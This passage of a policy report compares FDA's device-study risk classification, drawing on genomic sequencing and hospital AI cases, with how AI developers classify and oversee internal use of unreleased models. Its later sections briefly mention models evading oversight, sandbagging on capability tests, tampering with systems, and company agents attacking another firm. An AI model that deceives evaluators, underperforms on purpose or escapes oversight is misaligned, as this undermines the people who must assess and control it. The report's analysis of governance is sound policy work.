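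Some new tests produce results that no established test can confirm. FDA's example is a test that detects a viral infection before the body has made antibodies. If all the established tests detect antibodies, they cannot confirm an early positive, and the study loses the exemption, though it may still be nonsignificant-risk. A study also loses the exemption when no established test exists and doctors use the new result to choose treatment. The exemption therefore suits tests that do an existing job faster or more cheaply and tends to exclude those that could give doctors new information.

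Researchers have not always received a clear answer on whether they can avoid the problem by withholding results from doctors and subjects. The National Human Genome Research Institute's *Investigational Device Exemptions (IDEs) and Genomics Workshop* (2016) reports on a meeting the institute planned with FDA. When an audience member asked whether the IDE rules apply to a study that returns no results, FDA staff replied that it depended on several factors. The institute listed the question as still open.

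### Four projects that sequenced newborns

The best-documented complaint that FDA sets the risk category too high comes from research on newborns' genomes. In 2013 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded four academic projects to study what happens when doctors sequence a baby's DNA and give parents the results. Soon afterward, FDA told all four to send it a pre-submission, a request for feedback ahead of any application. FDA had described pre-submissions as voluntary, and the projects' review boards had not yet considered the risk. Milko, Chen and colleagues (2019), some of whom were researchers on the projects, write in *FDA oversight of NSIGHT genomic research* that they knew of no earlier case in which FDA had applied the IDE rules to NIH-funded clinical genomic research.

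| Project | Outcome | Time from pre-submission to final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Children's Mercy Hospital, Kansas City: rapid diagnosis of very ill infants | Nonsignificant-risk | About 2 months |
| University of California, San Francisco: sequencing of stored blood spots | Exempt, after the team dropped results about drug response | At least 15 months |
| BabySeq, Boston and Houston: results for sick and healthy newborns | Nonsignificant-risk, after the team narrowed the results it would return | 12 months |
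| NC NEXUS, University of North Carolina: results for parents, some about adult diseases | Significant-risk, and FDA approved the IDE | 23 months |

FDA questioned the Kansas City researchers' plan to tell doctors a provisional result before confirming it. The researchers answered that they would do this only for infants with a life-threatening condition that had a specific treatment, for whom waiting one or two weeks was more dangerous than a false positive. Within two weeks of asking, FDA classed the study as nonsignificant-risk. If this argument persuaded the agency, it compared the new test with the alternative, which it refuses to do for a modified pacemaker.

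The San Francisco team wanted to tell parents about gene variants that affect how a child responds to drugs. A commercial laboratory would confirm each result with a test doctors already used routinely. FDA still indicated that the study would be significant-risk, because the confirming test did not use Sanger sequencing, an older and widely trusted method of reading DNA, and lacked the validation data FDA wanted. The team dropped the drug results rather than pay for a more expensive test or file a full application.

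BabySeq's investigators argued that their test was an ordinary laboratory-developed test and so outside device regulation. FDA disagreed, saying that the test covered thousands of genes, so nobody could anticipate which medical conditions and treatment decisions would follow. The team then agreed to confirm every variant by Sanger sequencing and to report only childhood conditions with strong genetic evidence. According to *The BabySeq project*, an account of the study's design, the hospitals' review boards had approved the study as involving more than minimal risk. It is therefore an example of a study that poses more than minimal risk but is not significant-risk.

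The restriction later caused a problem when the team found that one baby had inherited from its mother a variant that raises the risk of cancer in adulthood. The protocol did not allow the team to report it, so the researchers had to amend the protocol urgently and notify FDA. The result could matter most to the mother, who is already an adult. FDA had considered the risks of giving families such results, but withholding them could also do harm.

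The North Carolina team kept its plan to offer some parents results about adult diseases and filed a full application. FDA approved the application nearly 16 months after making its significant-risk determination. FDA must act on an application within 30 days, so most of that time probably went into preparing the application and settling FDA's objections. The team also hired an independent data monitor and gave up looking for deleted or repeated stretches of DNA, because it could not find a reasonably priced confirmation method that it expected FDA to accept.

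Milko and colleagues put the average delay at 10 months in their summary and about 12 in their discussion. Either is a large part of a grant that typically lasts four or five years. BabySeq lost more than 12 months of recruitment, which is partly why it enrolled only 316 of a planned 480 newborns. The harm is mostly lost time, smaller samples and abandoned questions, which are hard to value in money. Turnover among FDA's reviewers added work because the researchers had to explain the science again to each new group.

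This account is the strongest evidence that classification can burden research heavily. It is weaker evidence that FDA was wrong, partly because the researchers wrote it themselves and considered ordinary board review sufficient. In the end, FDA classed only one of the four studies as significant-risk. The Kansas City team found FDA's questions helpful, as did its review board, which had to judge an unusual protocol. Some of the delay came from both sides' inexperience with a type of study FDA had rarely examined, so a later project might have moved faster.

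### A larger project with more money

The *All of Us* Research Program, an NIH effort to enroll at least a million people, could learn from the newborn projects' experience but still needed nearly two years for the FDA process. It planned to sequence participants' whole genomes and report findings from 59 genes linked to hereditary disease and 7 that affect responses to drugs. Its leaders consulted FDA early, and the agency determined that the study was significant-risk.

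*Whole-genome sequencing as an investigational device for return of hereditary disease risk* (Venner, Muzny and colleagues, 2022) describes how the program's laboratories and NIH staff spent 19 months discussing the requirements with FDA. They analyzed 1,210 validation samples to show that the sequencing was accurate. FDA wanted evidence for every gene in the reports, whereas professional guidelines generally accept a representative sample of sites. After the program applied, FDA sent further questions and typically wanted answers in three to five days. It then granted the IDE for a reduced plan that used only blood samples and covered fewer types of variant.

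In the validation, the method found every variant in patients' samples that earlier testing had identified as causing or likely to cause disease. It missed about 6% of deletions, where a piece of DNA is absent, but none of these was in the disease-causing group. Whether the validation was worth two years depends partly on scale. If a million people received reports and only 1 in 10,000 was wrong, 100 people would get a wrong result about a serious disease or a drug.

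FDA does not consider the number of subjects when it sets a study's risk category, so a study of 100 newborns can face the same requirements as one of a million adults. Venner and colleagues had three large sequencing centers with hundreds of stored patient samples between them. They acknowledged that a single laboratory would have struggled to meet the same requirements.

### Why FDA treats some results as serious risks

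At the 2016 workshop, FDA staff said they consider the worst thing that could happen if a result were wrong, and leave out the possible benefit and the size of the study. High accuracy does not lower the category, because the staff assume an error and then ask what would follow from it. In terms of the formula above, FDA largely ignores the probability of a wrong result and focuses on whether anyone will rely on it and how much harm that could cause.

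FDA is particularly concerned about test results that lead patients away from standard care. A patient with a curable cancer could die if a test result leads them to skip an effective drug. The risk is lower if the cancer has no good treatment. FDA consults professional guidelines to see what care a subject would otherwise receive. For some cancers, the guidelines recommend a clinical trial as a first choice, so subjects who join one are not giving up better care.

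The agency also treats results for healthy people as riskier than results for sick people. The workshop report does not explain why, but a good statistical reason is that a positive result is more likely to be wrong when the condition is rarer among the people tested. Suppose a test detects 99% of affected babies and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. If 1 in 10,000 healthy-looking newborns has the condition, screening 100,000 of them produces about 10 true positives and 100 false positives, so only 9% of the positives are correct. If 1 in 10 very ill infants has the condition, testing 1,000 of them produces 99 true positives and about 1 false positive, so about 99% of the positives are correct.

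Confirming the DNA sequence does not solve this problem completely, because Sanger sequencing can show that a variant is present but not that the baby will become ill. Kellie Kelm of FDA made this distinction when an audience member suggested that Sanger confirmation should exempt a hypothetical study of 100 healthy newborns. She said that testing healthy babies was not standard care, so Sanger sequencing was not "medically established" for that purpose. Yet NHGRI's *IDE Guide*, written for researchers, lists Sanger sequencing as a method FDA considers medically established and suggests that confirmation may make a study exempt. A researcher who followed the guide could reasonably claim an exemption that FDA's staff would reject.

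Researchers and board members at the workshop objected to the approach. Sara Chandros Hull, a board member at the institute, said there were no reported cases of significant harm from genetic research, and that studies had found few bad psychological outcomes. She suggested that genetic counseling, careful consent and expert review of the results could justify a nonsignificant-risk determination. FDA staff answered that such measures would not necessarily change the risk category. Jonathan Berg, who led the North Carolina study, thought it was difficult to judge risk without counting the benefit.

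Hull's point about the lack of reported harm deserves some weight, but a false reassurance about cancer might take 30 years to cause harm, and few doctors would then trace it back to a study. The problem with FDA's reasoning is that if the worst case alone decides, nearly any test for a serious disease is significant-risk once someone acts on its results, and the category no longer separates more dangerous studies from less dangerous ones. FDA's case is strongest when a study would replace effective care with an unproven result, and weaker when a study only adds information that counselors explain and doctors check, as in much of the newborn research.

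Kelm agreed with the workshop's moderator that a hypothetical study of healthy newborns would probably be significant-risk. The moderator thought a second hypothetical study, a trial matching 500 patients with relapsed colorectal cancer to drugs, might be nonsignificant-risk, but FDA's panelists would not agree without knowing which drugs the patients might receive. Kelm found the risk of a third, with 800,000 participants, almost impossible to assess because other researchers could analyze the data later and return new findings. A board working from the guidance alone might have struggled to predict these answers. David Litwack of FDA said that boards and investigators who had been diligent would face no consequences if the agency later overruled a nonsignificant-risk determination.

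### A shorter route for cancer drug trials

Companies often develop a cancer drug together with a test that selects the patients likely to benefit. The drug trial already needs an investigational new drug application (IND), the drug equivalent of an IDE application. Sponsors that wanted FDA to classify the test used to send a separate request to the center that regulates tests, according to *FDA finalizes guidance on streamlined IVD review*, a report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists.

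FDA's *Investigational In Vitro Diagnostics in Oncology Trials* (2019) lets a sponsor put both questions into the drug application. The protocol describes the test, the sample type, how common the relevant biological marker is, and how the result will affect each patient's treatment. FDA generally does not ask for detailed performance data at this stage. Its drug reviewers consult the device or biologics center and classify the test within the 30 days allowed for the drug application, instead of the 90 that FDA aims for when a sponsor asks separately. If the test is significant-risk, the sponsor must still get an IDE approved before starting the trial.

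The process is voluntary. It covers only cancer and only new drug applications, so a sponsor cannot use it to add a test to a trial already under way. It excludes trials that require a dangerous biopsy for the test and trials that do not need a drug application. A test used to choose between drugs already on the market, as Duke's was, could therefore be excluded.

Within those limits, the process addresses the main weakness of the nonsignificant-risk path. FDA sees the test before it is used on any patient, whatever risk category the sponsor expected, because the drug application already brings the protocol to the agency. This adds little work for either side. FDA could extend the process to other diseases, but a study of a test or software without a new drug would still have no drug application in which to raise the question of risk.

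### The dispute over laboratory-developed tests

A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. Examples include many genetic tests for cancer and most newborn screening tests. FDA long maintained that these tests were devices but mostly chose not to enforce the device rules against them, a policy called enforcement discretion. Laboratories instead follow the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), a separate federal program that inspects them every two years. CLIA inspectors review a test after the laboratory has started using it. They check whether the laboratory measures accurately, but not whether the result predicts anything useful about a patient's health.

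In 2022, Congress considered giving FDA explicit authority over laboratory-developed tests but left the proposal out of the bill that passed. FDA issued its own rule in 2024, which would have applied the device requirements to most of these tests over four years. Laboratory and pathology associations sued, and on March 31, 2025, a federal district court in Texas struck the rule down nationwide (Congressional Research Service, *District Court Rules FDA Lacks Authority to Regulate Laboratory Developed Tests*, 2025). McCarter & English's *Texas District Court Vacates FDA's Final Rule Expanding Oversight to Laboratory Tests* quotes the court's conclusion that "laboratory-developed test services are not medical 'devices'" under the statute.

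The government did not appeal, according to Levenson's *District court strikes down the FDA's final laboratory developed tests rule* (2025), and FDA withdrew the rule that September. Most laboratories welcomed the result, but some cancer specialists had supported the rule because they struggle to tell which of a growing number of tests they can trust when choosing a drug. Precision Medicine Online's *FDA Rule Dead and Buried, Oncologists Navigate Complex Lab Developed Test Landscape* reports that they still face that problem.

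The case concerned tests that laboratories offer to patients, but its reasoning could also apply to research. If a test is not a device, a study of it needs neither an IDE nor a risk determination. Congressional Research Service (2025) concludes that the ruling in practice removes most, if not all, of these tests from FDA's regulation. Haynes Boone's *FDA Reverses Final Rule Regulating Laboratory Developed Tests* describes the outcome more cautiously, as a return to enforcement discretion. On that view, the device rules might still apply to a study even if FDA chose not to enforce them. Other courts could also rule differently, because a district court's decision does not bind them.

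Review boards have given researchers conflicting advice, in guidance that carries no date and may be older than the ruling:

- The University of Michigan tells its researchers that a laboratory-developed test is also subject to the device rules if its intended use in a study is investigational. Running it in a CLIA-certified laboratory does not count as FDA clearance.
- Advarra's *Beginner's Guide to IRB Review of IVD Research*, from a large commercial board, says that neither FDA nor many boards enforce the device rules for these tests. A study may therefore not need a risk determination, though the consent form should explain the danger of a wrong result.
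- Another institution asked FDA about a laboratory that was already selling its test, and described the reply on the website of PRIM&R, an association for people who oversee research. FDA said it would not require an IDE solely because of the sales. The board then decided for itself whether the study was significant-risk.

The same study could get a full risk determination in Michigan and none at a board that follows Advarra's advice. A careful board can still ask what would happen to a patient who got a wrong result, because it must weigh the risks of any study it reviews. But if these tests are not devices, the rule requiring the most dangerous studies to go to FDA does not apply.

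The argument BabySeq made in 2014 would be much stronger today. *All of Us* would find it harder to make, because several separate laboratories sequence and interpret its samples, and a laboratory-developed test must stay within one laboratory. A university that does all the work in a single laboratory may now avoid requirements that a collaboration must meet, although a wrong result poses the same danger to patients in both studies.

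### When hospital software is an investigational device

Lawyers have asked whether the Texas decision also weakens FDA's authority over software. Bradley, a lawyer, suggested on the blog *Triage Health Law* that FDA might have to reconsider software-only products. For now, the agency still regulates some of them as devices.

A program is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease and none of the exclusions Congress added in 2016 applies. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists the exclusions, which cover software for hospital administration, healthy living, patient records, and storing or displaying data. Congress also excluded some programs that advise health professionals, if the professionals can independently review the basis for the advice. A model that makes a recommendation without showing usable reasons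 may fail that condition.

The IDE rules apply when a program is a device, FDA has not authorized it for the use in question, and researchers are testing its safety or effectiveness on people. Whether a program is a device depends heavily on its purpose in the study. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's evolving regulatory framework for AI use* contrasts software that uses self-reported conditions to find volunteers, which is probably not a device, with software that assigns subjects to treatments by judging how severe their disease is, which could be. A program that reminds subjects to take a drug is unlikely to concern FDA, but one that listens to a patient's cough, detects worsening lung disease and prompts a change of treatment may well be a device.

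Software can cause serious harm without physical contact with a patient. In August 2024, FDA sent a warning letter to a clinical investigator in Atlanta after an electronic dispensing algorithm without adequate safeguards led to a child receiving about ten times the maximum daily dose of a drug. FDA cited the investigator for departing from the study plan, not for lacking an IDE.

Hospitals commonly begin by running a new model silently, with its predictions hidden from doctors. A silent trial of diagnostic software may well be exempt, but it can lose the exemption once doctors see the predictions. A warning that a patient may soon develop a dangerous infection is hard to confirm in time, because it is meant to come before the usual signs appear.

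### How hospitals classify their own tools

Many hospitals do not judge the risk at all. Gary Weissman, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn LDI, the university's health policy institute, that many academic centers are building their own AI systems and that most consider these systems exempt from FDA oversight. He said the centers reason that FDA's authority covers only companies that market products across state lines.

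This is one informed observer's impression, so the true share could be quite different. The legal argument has some basis, since the main benefit of an IDE is permission to ship an unapproved device, and a hospital that writes a program for its own wards ships nothing. But the rule covers "all clinical investigations of devices to determine safety and effectiveness," apart from listed exemptions, and none of those is for software that stays in one hospital. A hospital can also avoid the question by treating a new tool as a service improvement instead of a study, in which case a review board may never see it.

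To classify its tools more formally, Mayo Clinic set up a board in 2022 to review software that its own staff develop (Loufek, Vidal and colleagues, 2024, *Embedding Internal Accountability Into Health Care Institutions*). Most voting members are practicing physicians, and the board also draws on law, engineering, research and business operations. It decides how FDA's rules would classify a program, recommends whether it needs to go to FDA, and advises on how to control the risks.

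Most of the programs do not meet the definition of a device and take a fast track. The development team spends a few hours describing the program and gathering evidence of quality checks, and regulatory experts then review it for about 30 minutes. Programs that might be devices get a full review, which often takes around two weeks and includes at least one board meeting. Small differences can determine whether a program is a device. A program that uses a single blood glucose result and a diagnosis of prediabetes to list possible next steps for a doctor is not a device, but one that analyzes a stream of readings from a glucose monitor is, because it interprets a pattern over time.

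Mayo's board has some advantages over an ordinary review board. Its members know software and the device rules, and they can see a program before anyone proposes a study. It also covers tools that go straight into patient care. But its main task is to decide whether a program is a device. A review board would still have to decide then whether a study of that device poses significant or nonsignificant risk.

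The board is also part of the institution that builds the programs and hopes to use them. Loufek and colleagues, who work at Mayo, describe the board's procedure in more detail than its accuracy. They write that hundreds of product teams have benefited, but in the published article there are question marks beside the figures for how many requests the board has received and how many got a full review. FDA could test the board's judgment by classifying a random sample of the fast-track programs itself. A hospital without Mayo's money may not be able to hire comparable experts.

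### Generative AI and proposals for new rules

Generative AI makes the worst case harder to identify. According to the Congressional Research Service, FDA had authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, but apparently none that used generative AI. A hospital that tests a generative AI tool for diagnosis or treatment is therefore probably studying an investigational device, unless one of the exclusions applies.

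In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on how it might evaluate these devices before they go on sale. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, reports that the agency is considering an approach loosely based on how hospitals examine and credential doctors. A developer would test the device against benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical use. FDA would evaluate the finished product as people will use it, not the general-purpose model it is built on, so the approach would not cover AI companies' own use of those models. The comment period closed on October 19.

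The paper concerns marketing, but clinical confirmation would require more studies on patients, and someone would have to classify the risk of each study. FDA also proposed to rate a program's risk on two scales. One runs from giving information to acting without a human, and the other from limited to severe consequences. A review board could use the same scales for a study. A chatbot that explains a diet sheet would rank low on both, while a program that adjusts insulin doses by itself would rank high on both. The scales are less useful for a general medical chatbot, because one patient might ask it about diet and the next about chest pain.

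FDA acknowledged that such a device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test in the usual way. It had the same difficulty with BabySeq, when it said it could not anticipate the possible findings from thousands of genes. The BabySeq team solved the problem by limiting the results it would return. Researchers could similarly restrict a chatbot to a few topics and have a clinician check each answer before the patient sees it. If they cannot enforce such limits, nearly any chatbot that advises patients about serious illness would probably be significant risk under FDA's worst-case approach.

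A hospital may also update its software several times during a study. Milko and colleagues complained that FDA judged their projects once, at the start, while the sequencing machines and analysis software kept improving. To address this problem, *All of Us* had an expert panel sort proposed changes by importance, so that only major ones needed FDA's approval in advance. A hospital could do the same for a model, but it would have to judge how much each update had changed the model's behavior, which may not be obvious from the size of the update.

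Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, argued in JAMA Health Forum in 2026 that Congress should create a regulatory framework specifically for AI models that academic medical centers develop and use. He opposes both regulating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. Three experts supported his proposal in interviews for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

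In December 2024, Weissman and two colleagues made a related proposal to adapt CLIA, the existing system for regulating laboratories. Under CLIA, a named director answers for each laboratory's work, and staff keep checking that a test performs properly where they use it. Local checks suit AI models well because a model that works in one hospital can fail in another with different patients or records. Weissman and his colleagues accept that someone would have to pay for the system and that software vendors might resist it. CLIA's inspectors also arrive after a laboratory has begun testing patients, so copying the system would not by itself provide a review before the first study.

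Others in the debate think FDA's existing powers are flexible enough. A separate framework would spare hospitals from deciding whether a program they never sell is a commercial device, but Congress would have to create it, and in 2022 Congress declined to settle the similar question about laboratory tests. The framework would also have to specify who classifies a tool's risk, since the hospital that built the tool would know the most about it but also benefit most from a low-risk classification.

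## What the device rules suggest for AI developers' use of unreleased models

AI companies have a similar conflict of interest when they use a new model themselves before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. By August 2026, Anthropic was using a still stronger unreleased model heavily within the company, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

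Employees can often do more with an internal model than customers can with the released version. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which developers design to comply with any request. Internal models may also be allowed to read private code, run programs on company servers and start training other models. A developer therefore can't judge the risk of internal use from the safeguards on its public product.

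Device sponsors and AI developers both make the first judgment of how dangerous their own unproven products are to use. A device sponsor, however, chooses between categories that FDA has defined, and a review board must agree before a nonsignificant-risk study starts. The AI laws of California, New York and the European Union have no such categories for internal use. An AI developer largely rates the risk on its own scale, and it can start using the model internally without the agreement of anyone outside the company.

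### Who has looked to the device rules

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for the AI safety organization Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) looked for precedents in industries where people use a dangerous product before it goes on sale. They reviewed literature on medical devices, drugs, nuclear reactors, experimental aircraft, biological agents, chemicals and pesticides. They then concentrated on the last three, because accidents with these seemed most like the ones they feared from AI: severe, fast, far-reaching and hard to reverse. A faulty implant can kill a subject, but the harm doesn't spread to people outside the study.

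In the industries they chose, the government usually has to approve work before it starts. A laboratory must register with the Department of Health and Human Services before it can possess certain toxins, and a company needs a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to test a new pesticide. But one of their examples resembles the nonsignificant-risk path. A company doing research on small quantities of a new chemical assesses the health risk itself and warns the people who may be exposed, without sending EPA the usual notice. An inspector can measure whether the company has kept to the quantity limit, but a measurable limit is harder to find for an AI model.

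Stix and colleagues also recommended that each AI company have one team to test a model before internal use and a separate board to decide whether to allow that use. They preferred a board of outside experts because its members would have fewer conflicts of interest. This resembles the division of work between a device sponsor and a review board.

Kwon and Casper contrast AI with drug trials, in which companies send FDA their protocols and results before and during testing. The contrast would also hold for significant-risk device studies, but not for nonsignificant-risk ones, where FDA's oversight is much like what they criticize in AI law. Neither their article nor the Apollo report analyzes the IDE rules.

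### How the laws leave the judgment to developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Kwon and Casper found that the two laws, as they stood in January 2026, had nearly identical provisions on internal use.

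Each law requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must review its assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally." It must also send the state a confidential summary of its internal-use assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developer has to describe its plan and follow it, but as Delaney and colleagues point out, neither law sets a minimum standard for the precautions.

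Neither law defines "extensively." It could refer to how many employees use the model, how many hours they use it, or how much the company relies on the results. FDA did not define "serious" either, but it has published examples and will classify a study on request.

The developer also decides which changes to a model matter. Its framework must explain how it determines that a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures." Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the model may be far more capable, though the company considered each change too small to report. A device sponsor has some of the same discretion in a significant-risk study, but it must tell FDA about even the smaller changes to a device or protocol within days.

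The quarterly reports summarize the test data but don't include it, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way in either law to check whether a summary is accurate.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest of the three to a system of classes. AI companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories define their own risk tiers and criteria for accepting risk. They must update their assessment when they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" their case for the model's safety, and they make that judgment themselves.

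The Act may not cover a model that never leaves the company. Its scope provision mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market. Kwon and Casper think most internal models are covered anyway, because developers build them into larger systems for their own use. Even if they are right, the detailed report on a model's abilities and test results is due only when the company puts the model on the market. Before that, European regulators mainly receive reports of serious incidents and a high-level description of the company's procedures.

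### A proposal for internal-use risk reports

Delaney and colleagues proposed a common standard in April 2026 for these reports, which the laws leave largely undefined. A developer would first ask whether an internal system is riskier than anything it has released, for example because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards. If so, it would ask whether the risk had grown since its last report. It would consider whether the model, or employees who might misuse it, had changed in ability, tendency to cause harm or access to sensitive systems. If the change had significantly undermined the earlier safety argument, the developer would send the regulator a new argument within 14 days. Otherwise it would still report every three months, in case many small changes had added up to a large one.

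For Mythos Preview, a 14-day deadline would have fallen on March 10, four weeks before the public heard of the model. A quarterly schedule is less dependable. If reports are due every 91 days and a model enters use at a random point in that cycle, a report has a 46% chance (42/91) of falling due within the first six weeks of use. On either schedule, the developer could start using the model without waiting for an answer, unlike the sponsor of a significant-risk device study.

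The proposal would require more candor than FDA does in a nonsignificant-risk explanation. Developers would have to present the best arguments against their own conclusions and explain any evidence they left out. But they would still decide whether a system was in scope and whether its risk had grown.

Delaney and colleagues would measure the risk of internal use against that of AI systems already available to the public. FDA refuses to make this comparison for a modified pacemaker. It makes sense for AI because keeping staff away from a model no more dangerous than one anybody can buy would not protect anyone. However, the baseline rises with every release. If a company released ten models in a row, each 10% riskier than the one before, no single step would look large, but the risk would end up at about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1^10).

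### How developers review internal use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outside users. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, the model has no live internet access. Before employees can use it outside research, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees can then use it with access to the internet and company systems.

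OpenAI makes these decisions itself. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal obligations and may define catastrophic risk differently.

Developers can also rewrite their own categories, whereas FDA would have to amend a regulation to change its definition of significant risk. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI called its original Preparedness Framework obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. Anthropic changed two of its risk thresholds before its August report. Frequent revision makes sense when models change this fast, but it lets a company move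 a threshold just as a model approaches it.

Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before using it internally, according to Delaney and colleagues. The review included checks for whether the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models and describes how the company monitors its staff's use of them. The company publishes these reports every three to six months.

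Anthropic has corrected its own judgments at least twice. SC Media reported that the company had raised its rating of one group of risks, including models tampering with an organization's systems, from "very low" to "low" after security incidents. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the filters had been off for 11 months and that Anthropic had downgraded a verdict it reached in February. The company deserves credit for publishing these corrections. But for months the February verdict relied on a safeguard that was not fully working, and a regulator reading only a summary would have been unlikely to notice.

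Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as Delaney and colleagues quote it, also describes illustrative precautions for "high-stakes internal deployments" in which a model might undermine human control. Because these precautions are illustrative, the company has more latitude than it would under a required review.

METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight" and based only on the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

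OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, named four organizations whose staff will assess the company's safety work from inside: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

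These assessors are the nearest thing in AI to a review board. But OpenAI describes their purpose as giving people a clearer view of how it manages risk, while a review board can refuse to let a study start. OpenAI chose the assessors itself, much as a device sponsor can choose among review boards.

### The two systems compared

| Question | Device studies | Internal use of AI models |
|---|---|---|
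| Who proposes the class? | The sponsor, using FDA's definition | The developer, using risk levels it defines |
| Who reviews it? | A review board; FDA too, if the sponsor applies | The developer's staff, sometimes with invited outsiders |
| Who can overrule it? | The board or FDA | The developer's leaders; the state laws provide no independent check |
| Does the regulator learn of low-risk decisions? | Usually not | In summary, about every three months, from large developers |
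| What records exist? | The sponsor's written reasons, which FDA can inspect, and the board's minutes | A public framework and confidential summaries; the developer keeps the test data |
| What penalty can follow? | A court order to stop, civil penalties or prosecution | In New York from 2027, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the New York fines.

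AI law is better than the device rules in one respect. A large developer has to tell the state something about internal use even when the developer considers the risk low, while FDA may never hear of a nonsignificant-risk study. New York will also have a register of large developers, but not of the models each one uses.

Device law provides a stronger remedy for mistakes, because FDA can reject a sponsor's classification and require an application. A developer that follows its own published plan and reaches the wrong answer in good faith may not have broken either state's law, because neither sets a standard that the answer must meet.

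### The case for letting developers classify first

Delays matter more for AI than for most devices. A 30-day review like FDA's would have taken up most of the six weeks in which Anthropic used Mythos Preview before announcing it. Developers also produce many short-lived variants of a model, and a regulator that had to approve each one would either hold up the work or approve them without much thought. Developers find many of a model's faults by using it internally, and a ban on all use before approval would cut off that evidence. The IDE was meant to solve much the same problem for devices.

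Most internal uses of an unreleased model are probably harmless. Asking the model to tidy a spreadsheet doesn't need a government review, but giving it control of a training run might. A system with two classes would let regulators spend their time on the riskier uses.

A model's developers know the most about it. Review boards have often lacked the expertise to judge devices, and a state office would have even more to learn about a model it had never used. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Even FDA, with a far larger staff, leaves most low-risk studies to review boards.

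These are good reasons to let developers make the first judgment, but not to keep it from the regulator. A short notice of each low-risk decision, like the one FDA proposed in 1978 and later dropped, would take a developer little time and let officials check a sample of the decisions.

### Incentives and what regulators don't see

A developer gains from a low rating because it can use the model sooner and with fewer restrictions. Kwon and Casper argue that using AI to do the work of scarce experts, including AI researchers, gives a company an advantage too valuable to give up. If a month's head start were worth $100 million to a company, New York's maximum fine of $3 million would not deter it from misclassifying a model, even if it were certain to be caught. Kwon and Casper list stronger penalties, such as blocking a company's product releases until it complies, or holding executives personally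 liable for knowingly misrepresenting an internal system. The Norian case suggests that executives would take personal liability seriously.

Developers don't always give their own models the lower risk rating. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability, which meant stronger safeguards. But OpenAI made the announcement less than two months after its agents had attacked another company, when a lower rating would have been hard to defend. A high rating for ability also helps advertise a model as powerful, a benefit that a device sponsor doesn't get from calling its implant dangerous.

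A device sponsor's later application can reveal its earlier studies to FDA. AI lacks this check, and a developer may never release its strongest model. Delaney and colleagues think companies may become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since releasing them would help competitors. Those models could be the riskiest to use internally, and no later application would bring them to a regulator's attention.

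Officials can make use of a power to demand information only if they know whom to ask. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But the bill's ban on noncompliant deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a powerful model internally for years undetected, unless an employee reported it.

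Employees are therefore an important source of information, as they could have been at Synthes. SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose jobs involve addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but an engineer in another department who notices a problem might not qualify. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act.

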